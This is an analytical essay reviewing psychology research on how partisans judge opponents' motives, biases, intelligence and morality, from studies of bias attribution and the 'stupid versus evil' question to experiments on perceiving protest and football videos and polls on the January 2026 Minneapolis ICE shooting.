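Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes one of Kennedy and Pronin's experiments, in which participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Kennedy and Pronin also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference. Participants seem to have judged her bias by how far her view was from their own.

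In another experiment, participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator either as prone to bias or as fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperative tactics, such as listening carefully to the senator's arguments, to competitive ones, such as attacking the senator's credibility. But this preference was weaker when the profile described the senator as prone to bias. In a further study, participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated. Faced with competitive tactics, they were also less hopeful of a peaceful resolution and more inclined to respond aggressively.

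Unlike Waytz and colleagues' correlations, the experiment with the senator can show cause and effect. The researchers controlled how biased the senator seemed, so the difference in tactics must have come from the description. The evidence for a spiral is weaker because Kennedy and Pronin tested its links separately, and what people say they would do to an imaginary senator may differ from what they do in a real dispute. The general preference for cooperation might also stop many quarrels from escalating.

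Calling someone biased is also a milder charge than saying he has a hidden motive. A critic who thought Bush had sincerely talked himself into believing in the weapons would call him biased, while one who thought Bush knew there were none would call him a liar. Kennedy and Pronin's results suggest that even thinking an opponent is biased is enough to make people less cooperative.

### Suspicion of people who aren't opponents

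Perhaps people think badly of others' motives in general, not just those of opponents. In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) tested whether people expect others to act on the worst of their motives. Their participants read about characters who had no connection with any rival group.

In one story, Simon wants to drive into town to buy a leaving present for his neighbour, and also to beat and rob a pensioner outside the welfare office. His car breaks down, so he has to choose between a bus that passes the shops and a train that goes to the welfare office. Participants predicted which he would choose, rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good), and said what they would choose themselves. The other stories involved a politician who wants both to give an unemployed engineer some work and to mislead her opponent's voters, a student choosing where to spend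 his summer, and a girl dressing for a party.

The first experiment included 323 people. The worse they rated the bad motive compared with the good one, the more likely they were to expect the character to act on the bad one (p = 0.016). This held after Walmsley and O'Madagain adjusted for how extreme the motives were, measured by each rating's distance from zero. Participants tended to choose the opposite course for themselves.

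The second experiment, with 967 people, used the same four stories and eight new ones. Across all twelve, the main result did not replicate. It reappeared among the 332 people who read the original stories (p = 0.015), but there was no sign of it among the 635 who read the new ones. The data were also poor, as Walmsley and O'Madagain acknowledge. They discarded 41 percent of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took the survey more than once.

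Walmsley and O'Madagain attribute the failure to the new stories. In one of them, a man considers a job caring for poor children partly to help them and partly to make his brother jealous. The good motives in these stories averaged 7.4 points from zero and the bad ones 5.6, so participants may have expected the characters to act on the stronger motive. This is plausible, but Walmsley and O'Madagain looked for the explanation after seeing the results, and their analysis had already adjusted for extremeness. If the adjustment worked well enough to support the result in the original stories, the same tendency should also have appeared in the new ones. The safest conclusion is that participants expected characters to act on the worse motive in four particular stories.

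Even there, expecting the worst may not be a fallacy. Few people would consider robbing a pensioner, so planning to do it reveals a lot about a person. Buying a present reveals much less, because kind and cruel people both do it. Walmsley and O'Madagain anticipate this objection and reply that assuming the bad motive is the main one is exactly the bias they mean. But they can't show that the assumption is mistaken, because Simon is fictional and never makes a choice.

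Their other finding did replicate across all twelve stories. Participants expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would prefer to behave. In *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* (2023), a small follow-up, 53 adolescent girls likewise rated themselves morally above the characters in every scenario. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because the stories gave the characters bad motives that most participants presumably didn't share. People also like to describe themselves favorably, even in an anonymous survey.

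Research on self-interest by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner provides better evidence of general cynicism. They argued in 1998, as Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) summarise it, that self-interest influences people less than they assume. In one study, participants overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. Participants also overestimated how much people's opinions on a policy depend on whether it would benefit their own group. Miller and Ratner measured these overestimates by comparing participants' guesses with their peers' own answers.

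Self-interest still matters in some decisions. In four studies, Tyler and colleagues found that people choosing between procedures picked the one they thought would bring them the best material outcome, but afterwards judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. An observer who saw only the choice would think them more self-interested than one who heard them evaluate the procedure later.

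People may even exaggerate their own selfishness. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, proposes that Western cultures teach people that self-interest is, and ought to be, a powerful motive, so they act and speak as if they were more self-interested than they are. Someone might volunteer out of sympathy but say that it looks good on a CV. A political activist has the opposite incentive, since she will persuade more people if she appears principled. So people may overstate or understate their self-interest, depending on what their audience respects.

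General cynicism about presidents can't explain why supporters and opponents of the war judged Bush so differently, because two equally suspicious groups would have given similar answers. But this difference doesn't show whether people think unusually badly of opponents or unusually well of allies. To find out, researchers would also need ratings of someone whose politics the respondents didn't know. In Fetchenhauer and colleagues' game, partisans treated such strangers much like allies, which supports the first explanation, at least for how people behave with money.

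### Disagreement and error

A cynical view of a leader can be correct. In June 1972 President Richard Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to limit its investigation of the Watergate break-in, supposedly for reasons of national security. His critics suspected that he was protecting himself, and his own recordings later proved them right. Anyone who had dismissed their suspicion as typical partisan bias would have been wrong.

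No comparable recording has settled the argument about Bush. Stieb (2023) reviews the scholarship on the war and finds that historians and political scientists still disagree about whether the administration mainly wanted security from future attacks or American primacy. They also disagree about whether the diplomacy of the autumn and winter before the war was a real attempt to avoid it or a way to legitimise a decision Bush had already made. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, rejects the usual explanations, which include weapons, spreading democracy and pleasing domestic interest groups, and argues that the United States fought to demonstrate its power and protect its standing.

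The administration's own statements don't settle the matter either. *Rhetoric and Recollection* (2017), a systematic analysis of its official speeches and statements, found that the administration gave many justifications, which changed over time. It sometimes cited international law, human rights and freedom more often than the weapons and terrorist links that people mostly remember. A suspicious listener could take the changes as a sign that none of the reasons was the real one, while a sympathetic listener could reply that governments often have several reasons for a war and stress different ones to different audiences.

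Both listeners might be partly right, because a president can have several motives at once. If Bush wanted both to prevent another attack and to show off American power, a supporter who mentioned self-defence and an opponent who mentioned a hidden motive would give different answers without contradicting each other.

When people give contradictory answers to the same question, some of them must be wrong. Suppose for simplicity that Bush either was or wasn't aiming to do good. If he was, 30 percent of supporters and 73 percent of opponents got it wrong. If he wasn't, 70 percent of supporters and 27 percent of opponents did. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, about half of the respondents were wrong either way, but the survey results don't show which half.

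Researchers can more easily measure errors in people's guesses about opponents' opinions, because they can check the guesses against what the opponents say. In the summer of 1989, Robinson and colleagues questioned 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups about six women who had decided to have abortions, for reasons ranging from rape to career plans. Participants rated their own sympathy for each woman and then estimated how typical supporters of each side would answer. Pro-choice participants were on average 2.0 points more sympathetic than pro-life participants, but they expected a gap of 3.3 points, and pro-life participants expected 3.7.

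The pro-life participants were just as wrong about their own side as their opponents were. Their own sympathy averaged 4.3, but pro-choice participants had guessed 3.6 for a typical pro-life supporter, and pro-life participants had guessed 3.4. In a second study, about a racial attack in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York, people who belonged to neither side also overestimated how far apart liberals and conservatives were. So people can make this mistake without being hostile to the other side, or even having a side of their own. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that partisans similarly exaggerated how strongly typical members of their own side held that side's moral values.

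One of Robinson and colleagues' results concerns why people hold their beliefs, rather than what they believe, and it doesn't depend on any outside standard. In both studies, partisans said that ideology influenced their own views less than it influenced the views of either the other side or people on their own side. They can't all be right about their own side, because partisans can't on average be less ideological than the average partisan. Some participants may have taken a "typical" supporter to mean an especially committed one, which would explain part of the difference. But the participants in the abortion study were activists, and were probably more committed than most people on their side. They seem to have misjudged either their own reasons or those of their allies, even though they had no dispute with those allies and had good reason to think well of them.

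## Whether opposing voters are thought to have bad values or bad reasoning

A person whose vote seems wrong to an observer may want bad things, or may want good things and reason badly about how to get them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the first is a fault in the reward and the second is a fault in the planner, and the vote alone can't show which it is. Political writers often leave both possibilities open. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) collects several versions of the phrase "didn't know or didn't care", including one about George W. Bush's White House and stem cells and another about Senator Bernie Sanders and money.

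The columnist Charles Krauthammer claimed that "Conservatives think liberals are stupid, and liberals think conservatives are evil." Hartman and colleagues tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans and found that both sides considered their opponents more stupid than evil. If people mostly find fault with their opponents' reasoning, the research on hatred may understate how often they agree about what those opponents want.

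### Twelve descriptions

In the first study, 304 liberals and 177 conservatives from Mechanical Turk rated how many people on each side fit each of twelve descriptions, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Six descriptions were about unintelligence: irrational, illogical, not smart, not thinking clearly, not appreciating facts, and impossible to reason with. The other six were about immorality: immoral, not good people, having bad intentions, having a bad moral character, willing to harm others, and not caring about others.

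Calling people stupid and calling them evil could both be ways of expressing dislike. To test this, Hartman and colleagues compared a statistical model that explained all twelve ratings by a single attitude with one that used separate attitudes about intelligence and morality. For opponents, the two-attitude model fitted much better (0.97 against 0.86 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). For people's own side, its advantage was smaller (0.98 against 0.93). So people distinguished between their opponents' intelligence and morality, but had something closer to a single good or bad opinion of their own side.

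Part of this contrast may arise because people rated their own side near the bottom of the scale, which left little room to rate the two faults differently. In some of the later studies, as many as 36 percent gave the lowest possible rating. In the third study, the model with two attitudes also did only slightly better for opponents (0.96 against 0.93).

The average ratings in the four studies were as follows.

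| Study | Opponents: unintelligent | Opponents: immoral | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liberals and conservatives in general | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| 2. Votes in North Carolina | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 3. Democrats and Republicans, national sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 4. Democrats and Republicans, Mechanical Turk | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

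The second study was about real votes on six amendments to North Carolina's constitution in November 2018. The amendments concerned hunting rights, protections for crime victims, photo identification for voters, the maximum income tax, the size of the ethics board and the governor's power to appoint judges. Three weeks after the vote, Hartman and colleagues told 209 liberals and 161 conservatives from the state that conservatives had generally approved all six and liberals had generally rejected them. Participants then used the twelve descriptions to explain why so many people on each side had voted that way.

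The gap between unintelligence and immorality was wider in this study than in any of the others, at almost a full point for opponents. But participants gave a single set of ratings for all six votes, so the ratings couldn't show whether they judged some votes differently from others. A liberal, for example, might think that people who voted to protect hunting were confused and that people who voted for photo identification wanted to keep others from voting. Participants also couldn't offer a respectable reason for a vote, such as a wish for secure elections, and the most charitable answer they could give was that almost no one on the other side had these faults.

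The third study used a survey company's sample, which the researchers describe as representative of the country. After they excluded 501 people who failed an attention check and 216 independents, 312 Democrats and 321 Republicans remained. Two-thirds of them were women, so the sample was only roughly representative. The gap for opponents was smallest in this study, at 0.37 points. Democrats judged Republicans more harshly overall than Republicans judged Democrats, but both parties gave higher ratings for unintelligence, so Krauthammer seems to have been right about conservatives and wrong about liberals.

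The descriptions of unintelligence may be milder than those of immorality. Most people would admit that some of their friends aren't thinking clearly, but fewer would say that their friends have a bad moral character. Consistent with this, people also rated their own side higher on unintelligence than on immorality in all four studies, though only slightly in the last two. A fairer test compares how much worse people rated opponents than their own side on the same descriptions. In the first study, the difference was 1.69 points for unintelligence and 1.21 for immorality, and in the third it was 2.35 and 2.09. By this measure, people still found more fault with their opponents' reasoning than with their morals, but not by much.

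In the fourth study, 96 Democrats and 80 Republicans also guessed what the average member of each party thought of the other (a "meta-perception"). They overestimated how harshly each party judged the other. Republicans also expected Democrats to rate them as equally immoral and unintelligent, but Democrats rated them lower on immorality than on unintelligence.

### Conflicting polls

Earlier polls gave conflicting results. Hartman and colleagues report that in a 2019 Pew Research Center poll, 55 percent of Republicans said Democrats were more immoral than other Americans, while only 36 percent said they were more unintelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47 and 38 percent. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2018), however, 54 percent of Democrats chose "ignorant" to describe Republicans and 21 percent chose "evil". Among Republicans describing Democrats, the figures were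 49 and 23 percent.

The Axios result depends heavily on the word "evil", which is so extreme that many people who think badly of their opponents' values would hesitate to use it. In the same poll, 61 percent of Democrats called Republicans racist, bigoted or sexist, and 54 percent of Republicans called Democrats spiteful. In each party, more people accused their opponents of these bad values than called them ignorant.

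The Pew result depends just as much on the word "unintelligent". Pew Research Center's *As Partisan Hostility Grows, Signs of Frustration With the Two-Party System* (2022) found that 72 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats considered the other party more immoral than other Americans, while 51 and 52 percent, respectively, considered it more unintelligent. But 69 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats considered it more closed-minded. Closed-mindedness is a fault of reasoning, and it is closer than low intelligence to "impossible to reason with", one of the descriptions Hartman and colleagues used. By this measure, Democrats criticised their opponents' reasoning more often than their morals, and Republicans criticised both about equally.

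Hartman and colleagues suspect that the comparison with other Americans also matters. Someone who thinks the whole country is badly informed can think her opponents are ignorant without thinking they are more ignorant than other Americans.

Those data predate the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and opinions have since become harsher. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of each party calling the other immoral rose by 16 or 17 percentage points, only slightly more than the share calling it unintelligent, which rose by 14 or 15. In a June 2026 poll by the Pell Center (2026), 60 percent of Democrats agreed that Republicans are immoral and 68 percent that they are dangerous, but the list of descriptions they judged included nothing about intelligence.

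People may also think about their opponents' character less than these lists suggest. ABC News (2026) reported what Republicans said when they criticized Democrats in their own words. Most commonly, they expressed general dislike (11 percent), called Democrats too liberal or socialist (11 percent) or disagreed with their policies or "woke" views (10 percent). Only 6 percent called Democrats morally wrong, evil, violent or ignorant.

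### Plain moral wrongs

None of these surveys can show whether the charges are fair. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) checked part of the moral charge by asking about acts that almost everyone condemns: tax fraud, embezzlement, wrongful imprisonment, animal abuse, watching child pornography, cheating on a spouse and, in one study, homicide.

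In the main survey by Puryear and colleagues, 515 Democrats and 185 Republicans estimated what percentage of each party found each act acceptable. On average, they guessed 22.8 percent for the opposing party and 13.2 percent for their own. In a separate survey of 641 people, fewer than 5 percent of either side approved of any of the acts. The researchers call this exaggeration the basic morality bias.

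About half of the error is unrelated to party. People overestimated approval on their own side by at least 8 percentage points, probably because they tend to guess too high when the true figure is very small. They overestimated approval among opponents by about 10 points more. Actual approval may also be somewhat higher than reported, since few people who tolerate child pornography would admit it in a survey.

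The researchers offered half of the participants 50 cents for estimates within 5 percent of the truth. Those participants' estimates for opponents were only about 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In Waytz and colleagues' study, by contrast, a bonus reversed the ratings of love and hate. People may be surer that some of their opponents tolerate terrible things than about what motivates the party as a whole, or 50 cents may have been too little to make them reconsider.

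Other research also suggests that partisans underestimate their opponents' morals. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of experiments on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which liberals and conservatives each expected the other side to be less sensitive to moral norms. The two groups' own answers did not reliably differ in sensitivity to those norms.

Puryear and colleagues then tried to correct the belief. In one experiment, 810 people expected to solve word puzzles with a partner called TylerK. Some learned that he shared their politics, some that he strongly opposed them, and some that he opposed them but considered six of the acts immoral. Participants rated how much he lacked human qualities on a seven-point scale, with items such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

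| What participants knew about TylerK | Lack of human qualities | Puzzles they expected him to solve | Asked for another partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 3.75 | 5.10 | 16.7% |
| Opponent who condemns the six acts | 2.60 | 5.74 | 9.8% |
| Political ally | 2.66 | 5.62 | 5.8% |

Learning that a political opponent disapproved of fraud and animal abuse made the opponent seem as human as an ally. This is surprising because almost everybody disapproves of these things. In a pilot study, 80 percent of people said such information would not change their opinion of someone.

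The moral content explained only part of the effect. In another experiment, participants learned either that an opponent condemned the six acts or that he enjoyed ordinary activities such as listening to music and taking walks. Learning about the activities made him seem more human, by almost three-quarters as much as learning that he condemned the acts.

A final experiment with 326 people tested whether the effect would spread from one opponent to the whole party. Participants who knew nothing about their opponent's morals guessed that 15.4 percent of the opposing party approved of such acts. Those who learned that the opponent condemned all six acts guessed 8.5 percent. Those who learned of the opponent's condemnation of only one act guessed 16.3 percent, so this wasn't enough to correct the belief, though it did make both the opponent and the party seem more human. Puryear and colleagues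 did not test how long any of these effects last.

### Foolish majorities and wicked minorities

Hartman and colleagues found people somewhat reluctant to call their opponents immoral, and Puryear and colleagues found them too ready to think that opponents accept immoral acts. These results are compatible because Hartman and colleagues compared how readily people call opponents immoral with how readily they call them stupid, while Puryear and colleagues compared people's guesses about opponents with the opponents' own answers. People who guess that 23 percent of their opponents tolerate obvious wrongs still think that most condemn them. Someone who thinks that most of the other party is foolish and a minority is immoral could give the answers found in both sets of studies. People may exaggerate their opponents' stupidity even more than their immorality, but neither group of researchers compared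 the ratings of intelligence with any measure of it.

But the charges of bad values and bad reasoning are not completely independent. Participants who learned that TylerK had ordinary morals also expected him to solve more puzzles, although his views on embezzlement are little evidence of his skill with words. The scale of human qualities also mixes the two, since it includes being rational and thinking clearly.

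People therefore don't seem to usually see the average opposing voter as driven by hatred. Waytz and colleagues' questionnaire gave Americans no way to say that the other party was mainly confused. But people can think their opponents are both confused and hateful, and Hartman and colleagues' participants did consider opponents much more immoral than their own side. People may also judge leaders differently from voters. An ordinary voter may well not know what a policy will do, but a president has advisers to explain it, so ignorance is a less convincing excuse for Bush than for the people who voted for him.

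Armstrong claims that people agree on both what others want and how rational they are. Even if people mostly find fault with their opponents' reasoning, this only partly supports the claim, because each side considers the other irrational and itself fairly sensible.

### Good deep down

Hartman and colleagues expected people to hesitate to accuse opponents of bad values because of research on the true self. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman define this as the characteristics that people think make someone who they really are, deep down. People usually think the true self is good. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, about 800 participants rated other people's true selves, on average, 71.8 for being good and 27.2 for being bad, and their own 82.8 and 15.0. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports the same tendency among misanthropes.

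The belief in a good true self can extend to members of feared groups. Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble 'True Self' May Help Heal Our Divisions* describes three experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara. In the first, two months after the December 2015 Islamist attack in San Bernardino, California, 613 Americans read about men with Arab or traditionally American names who behaved well or badly. They judged the true selves of the men with Arab names to be as good as those of the men with American names. In the third, 678 people divided 50 cents between the American Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent, and gave the Syrian charity more if they had first answered a question about the true self.

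This generosity may have limits. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion, a critic named Umbres pointed out that antisemites in Nazi Germany thought Jews were outwardly law-abiding but evil underneath. Strohminger replied that people may loathe some groups so much that they see them as bad deep down, which would be an important exception to the general tendency. Most people in the United States don't seem to see opposing voters this way, though the angriest partisans may.

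A Democrat can also believe that Republicans are good deep down without accepting their own account of what they want. She may think that they would share her values if they thought clearly. This is kinder than saying that they hate people, but a Republican who has thought carefully about his values would reject it just as firmly.

### Ignorance, ill will and blame

People can reasonably respond to ignorance and ill will in different ways. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, distinguish judging that someone has done wrong from blaming him, which they define as taking a hostile attitude towards him. A person can think a law is terrible, and work to repeal it, without hating the people who voted for it. How much she blames them depends partly on whether she thinks they foresaw and wanted its effects.

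Alam and Gill give the example of Republicans who support a candidate opposed to abortion. Once in office, he changes the law so that rape victims must carry the pregnancy to term. Democrats may be furious with everyone who supported him. But some supporters may not have known he would do this, and most Republicans think abortion should be legal after rape. A Democrat who learns this has less reason to blame the voters, though just as much reason to oppose the law.

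People also blame others for harm they should have foreseen, so ignorance is not always an excuse. In a classic study that Alam and Gill describe, teachers were more critical of students who could have worked harder than of students who got equally low marks but had low IQs. By the same logic, an opponent who isn't smart deserves less blame than one who won't listen to reason. Hartman and colleagues counted both as unintelligence, so a high score doesn't show whether people are excusing their opponents or condemning them.

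Hanlon's razor is an old saying that recommends explaining things by stupidity rather than malice wherever possible. *Political polarization* proposes replacing "stupidity" with "ignorance". Ignorance is easier to change than stupidity, because someone who is merely ignorant can learn the missing facts. Giving the same facts to someone who wants to do harm might just help him do it more effectively, so his opponents would do better to outvote or restrain him.

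People who want to reduce hostility between the parties face a similar choice. If partisans think their opponents have no good reasons, showing them some may help. In one experiment that Alam and Gill describe, people read strong arguments for the other side of a dispute, such as the one over animal testing, and afterwards thought their opponents were more moral and more intelligent. If partisans think their opponents tolerate fraud and cruelty, Puryear and colleagues' correction addresses the mistake more directly.

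When opponents really do hold different values, explaining how they came to hold them may help. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* found that explanations about family, community and other formative experiences reduced animosity. According to Alam and Gill, such explanations reduced blame less in politics than elsewhere, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in a set of political experiments compared with 0.94 in one set of non-political ones.

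Much of Alam and Gill's case rests on reinterpreting older experiments. They acknowledge that these experiments weren't designed to test blame and often didn't measure the judgments the theory depends on.

Hartman and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce hostility should focus on helping people recognise their opponents' intelligence. But the more common criticism of opponents isn't necessarily the more harmful one. In *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, partisans felt less empathy for opponents whose suffering was unrelated to politics. The results suggest that this was because partisans considered their opponents immoral, not just because they disliked them. Alam and Gill cite research in which hating the other party's members or considering them immoral strongly predicted antidemocratic attitudes, while feeling distant from them did not. That research didn't measure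 whether people thought their opponents were stupid, so it can't show whether that belief is any less dangerous.

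## One video, two accounts of what the person intended

The people in those surveys were judging millions of voters whose actions they had never seen. Opponents might agree more if they all saw the same act on film. Researchers have tried this with a protest, a football game and a march. Pollsters had a much graver case after a woman was killed in Minneapolis in January 2026.

People who disagree about a video may disagree about what physically happened, what the person was trying to do, or whether the response was justified. Viewers often mix these questions together, but it helps to separate them.

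### The same protest, described two ways

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed all their participants the same video of a demonstration. They told half of them that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that the demonstrators were outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the US armed forces.

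Dan Kahan's blog post *I see "They Saw a Protest"* (2012) describes how participants played jurors in a lawsuit that the protesters had brought against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into the building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately. The jurors watched the video, reported what they saw, and decided whether the protesters had broken a law against intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people on their way in.

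Neither story was true. The researchers had looked for stock footage that fit both stories, but anti-abortion protesters tend to look very different from anti-military protesters. So they edited 90 minutes of film of the Westboro Baptist Church, an anti-gay group that draws large crowds of counter-demonstrators, on a visit to Cambridge, Massachusetts. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever story the researchers told them.

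Kahan and his colleagues sorted the participants by cultural outlook instead of by party. They used two scales, one from hierarchical (favouring rank and authority) to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian (putting the needs of the group first), which together give four groups. The scales derive from the work of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that Douglas and Wildavsky thought people's beliefs about dangers reflect the kind of society they favour. According to *Key Insight*, a post on the research project's website, each pair of opposite groups disagreed about the protest in its own way, which a single scale from left to right could not fully capture.

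Egalitarian individualists, for example, would tend to dislike a protest against abortion and like one against the ban on gay soldiers, while hierarchical communitarians would tend to feel the reverse. When both groups were told the protest was about the same issue, they disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. People with the same outlook also disagreed sharply when they were told the protest was about different issues.

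This second comparison is more informative. Hierarchical people might answer differently from egalitarians simply because they trust the police more, but that trust would affect their answers equally whichever protest they thought they were watching. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the story itself must have caused the difference between people who shared an outlook.

Some of the questions the jurors answered were about purpose. A man shouting beside a door may want to frighten people away or change their minds, and only the first is intimidation. Other questions were about physical events, such as whether protesters screamed in pedestrians' faces or stopped them from going in, and the jurors disagreed about these too. So people can argue about motives without first agreeing on what happened.

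Kahan thinks the jurors were unconsciously motivated to see threats and blocking when a protest offended their values. American free speech law lets the state punish protesters for blocking a door but not for holding offensive opinions. But a juror who sees a blocked door because they dislike the protesters' opinion can punish the opinion without realising it.

The experiment doesn't establish that the jurors misperceived the video, however. They knew which side each answer would help, so some may have reported whatever supported the verdict they wanted. Others may have used their beliefs about such protests to interpret an unclear shove, which is reasonable when a film leaves something out. The researchers could have distinguished between some of these possibilities by telling another group what the protest was about only after the video. If those jurors had disagreed just as much, that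 would have shown that the information affected how they remembered or reported the scene, since it came too late to affect what they saw.

### A football game and a march

Kahan and his colleagues took their title and their idea from a study of a college football game that Dartmouth played at Princeton on 23 November 1951. Princeton won, but its star, Dick Kazmaier, left the field with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player later left with a broken leg. In the following weeks, each school's student newspaper accused the other side of dirty play or of making unjustified accusations.

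In *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril showed students at both colleges the same film of the match and asked them to mark every infraction they saw.

| Students watching the film | Infractions by Dartmouth (average) | Infractions by Princeton (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 at Dartmouth | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 at Princeton | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about Princeton's play but disagreed about Dartmouth's. The Princeton students also differed widely among themselves. Their counts of Dartmouth's infractions had a standard deviation of 5.7, so counts of five and fifteen were both within the ordinary range.

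A week after the match, Hastorf and Cantril had also given 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students a questionnaire that included questions about motives. Fifty-five percent of Princeton students said there was some truth in the charges against Dartmouth, compared with 10 percent of Dartmouth students. But the two groups had different charges in mind. Most Dartmouth students (71 percent) thought their team was being accused of trying to get Kazmaier, compared with 47 percent of Princeton students. Students could name more than one charge, and 35 percent at Princeton named unnecessary roughness, compared with 8 percent at Dartmouth. A Princeton student who thought Dartmouth had been too rough was therefore not contradicting a Dartmouth student who denied that the team had deliberately attacked Kazmaier.

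The students disagreed just as much about why anyone had made the charges. At Princeton, 46 percent said it was to prevent such a game from happening again, but only 2 percent at Dartmouth agreed. Seventy percent of Dartmouth students attributed the charges to the injury to Princeton's star. Similarly, in the Iraq War studies, people thought that those who agreed with them were acting on principle.

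Hastorf and Cantril's results don't require their radical conclusion that there was no single game "out there" to observe and that each student experienced a different one. Students at the two colleges counted nearly the same number of infractions by Princeton, and the officials had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25. Yards aren't a count of infractions, and referees make mistakes, but the penalties suggest that Dartmouth may have played the rougher game. If so, the Dartmouth students missed some of their own team's infractions.

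Boon and Davies noted in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall* (1996) that researchers have widely cited the study as evidence that witnesses distort events without meaning to. The counts alone can't show this, because a loyal student could have seen a foul and declined to mark it. An anecdote from Hastorf and Cantril is better evidence of sincerity. A Dartmouth alumnus watched the film, couldn't find the infractions he had heard about, and telegraphed the college to ask for the part he thought was missing, saying his group had the equipment to splice it back in.

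Calling a football foul is partly a matter of judgment, so neither count can be called correct. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson avoided this problem in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* (2021) by asking about things that were definitely not in their film. They showed 351 Americans the same 87 seconds of the 2017 Women's March in Washington, a peaceful protest prompted largely by Donald Trump's inauguration, and then asked how many times they had seen various things. The list included nine things that were not in the film, most of them discreditable, such as fights, burning objects and broken windows.

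On average, the 109 Trump supporters reported 1.61 of these nine things and everyone else reported 0.90. Both groups reported an average of 0.70 things that were absent but harmless, such as pets and cartoons, and did about equally well on things that were there. Trump supporters therefore don't seem to have been less attentive, but their extra mistakes all made the protesters look bad.

The difference was modest, though, and the others also reported things that never happened. Everyone saw a protest against Trump, so the study can't show whether his opponents would make the same mistakes about a rally in his favour. Participants were told to watch very closely, but they received a flat $1, so wrong answers didn't reduce their pay. Hennessey and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which committed Trump supporters looked at photographs of two inauguration crowds and picked Trump's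 as the larger, though it was obviously smaller than Barack Obama's. It is hard to believe they saw it that way. They may have been showing support for Trump, as partisans may do when they answer questions about the economy, and reports of broken windows could also have been a way of showing support.

### The killing of Renee Good

On 7 January 2026, Jonathan Ross, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. The federal government was cracking down on immigration in the city, and people were protesting against the crackdown. Good's partner, Becca Good, said that she and Renee had stopped to support their neighbours during an operation.

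McCormack and Vancleave (2026) describe the bystander videos for the Associated Press in *Renee Good's family sues US government and immigration officials over her killing*. Good sat honking at the wheel of a red SUV that blocked part of the road. Two officers with covered faces got out of a truck, and one ordered her to get out of the car. She reversed briefly and then turned the steering wheel as he repeated the order. At almost the same moment, Becca Good shouted "Drive, baby, drive!" from the street. An officer in front of the car drew his gun and fired into the windshield, lurching back as the car turned away from him. He then fired twice more from near the open driver's window.

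FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026) collects politicians' opposing explanations of these few seconds. President Trump wrote that Good had "violently, willfully, and viciously" run over the officer, and that he seemed to have shot her in self-defence. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, called Good's actions an apparent attempt to kill or injure agents and "an act of domestic terrorism". Vice President JD Vance said that Good was trying to ram the officer with her car.

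Minneapolis's mayor, Jacob Frey, had also seen a video and said it showed an agent "recklessly using power". Governor Tim Walz objected that Noem had already decided what Good's motive was. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had concluded from watching the video that Good "had been murdered", in FactCheck.org's paraphrase.

Administration officials were confident that Good intended to kill and that Ross was afraid. Their critics were confident that Ross was reckless or worse, and most thought Good was driving away. The turn of the wheel fits an attempt to leave better than an attempt to hit a man standing in front of the car. But someone who already thought Good was there to fight the agents could reply that she chose to drive forward with one of them close to her bumper.

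The early videos ruled out part of what Trump had said. The closer one showed that the car did not run Ross over, but not whether it touched him. The rest was harder to settle from video. John Black, a former police officer who serves as an expert witness, told FactCheck.org that "no video can tell you what occurs in the mind of the actor". He was talking about Ross, but the same is true of Good, who can no longer say what she meant to do.

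### The collision and the motive

YouGov and *The Economist* polled Americans twice about the shooting. In the first poll, on 9–12 January, YouGov (2026) found that 69 percent had seen video of it. Half of Americans thought the shooting was not justified, and 30 percent thought it was. In the second, on 16–19 January, YouGov asked in much more detail what people believed had happened, and published many of the answers by party.

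| What respondents said | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's car hit an agent | 37% | 13% | 67% |
| An agent was injured | 26% | 4% | 54% |
| Good threatened agents | 29% | 3% | 61% |
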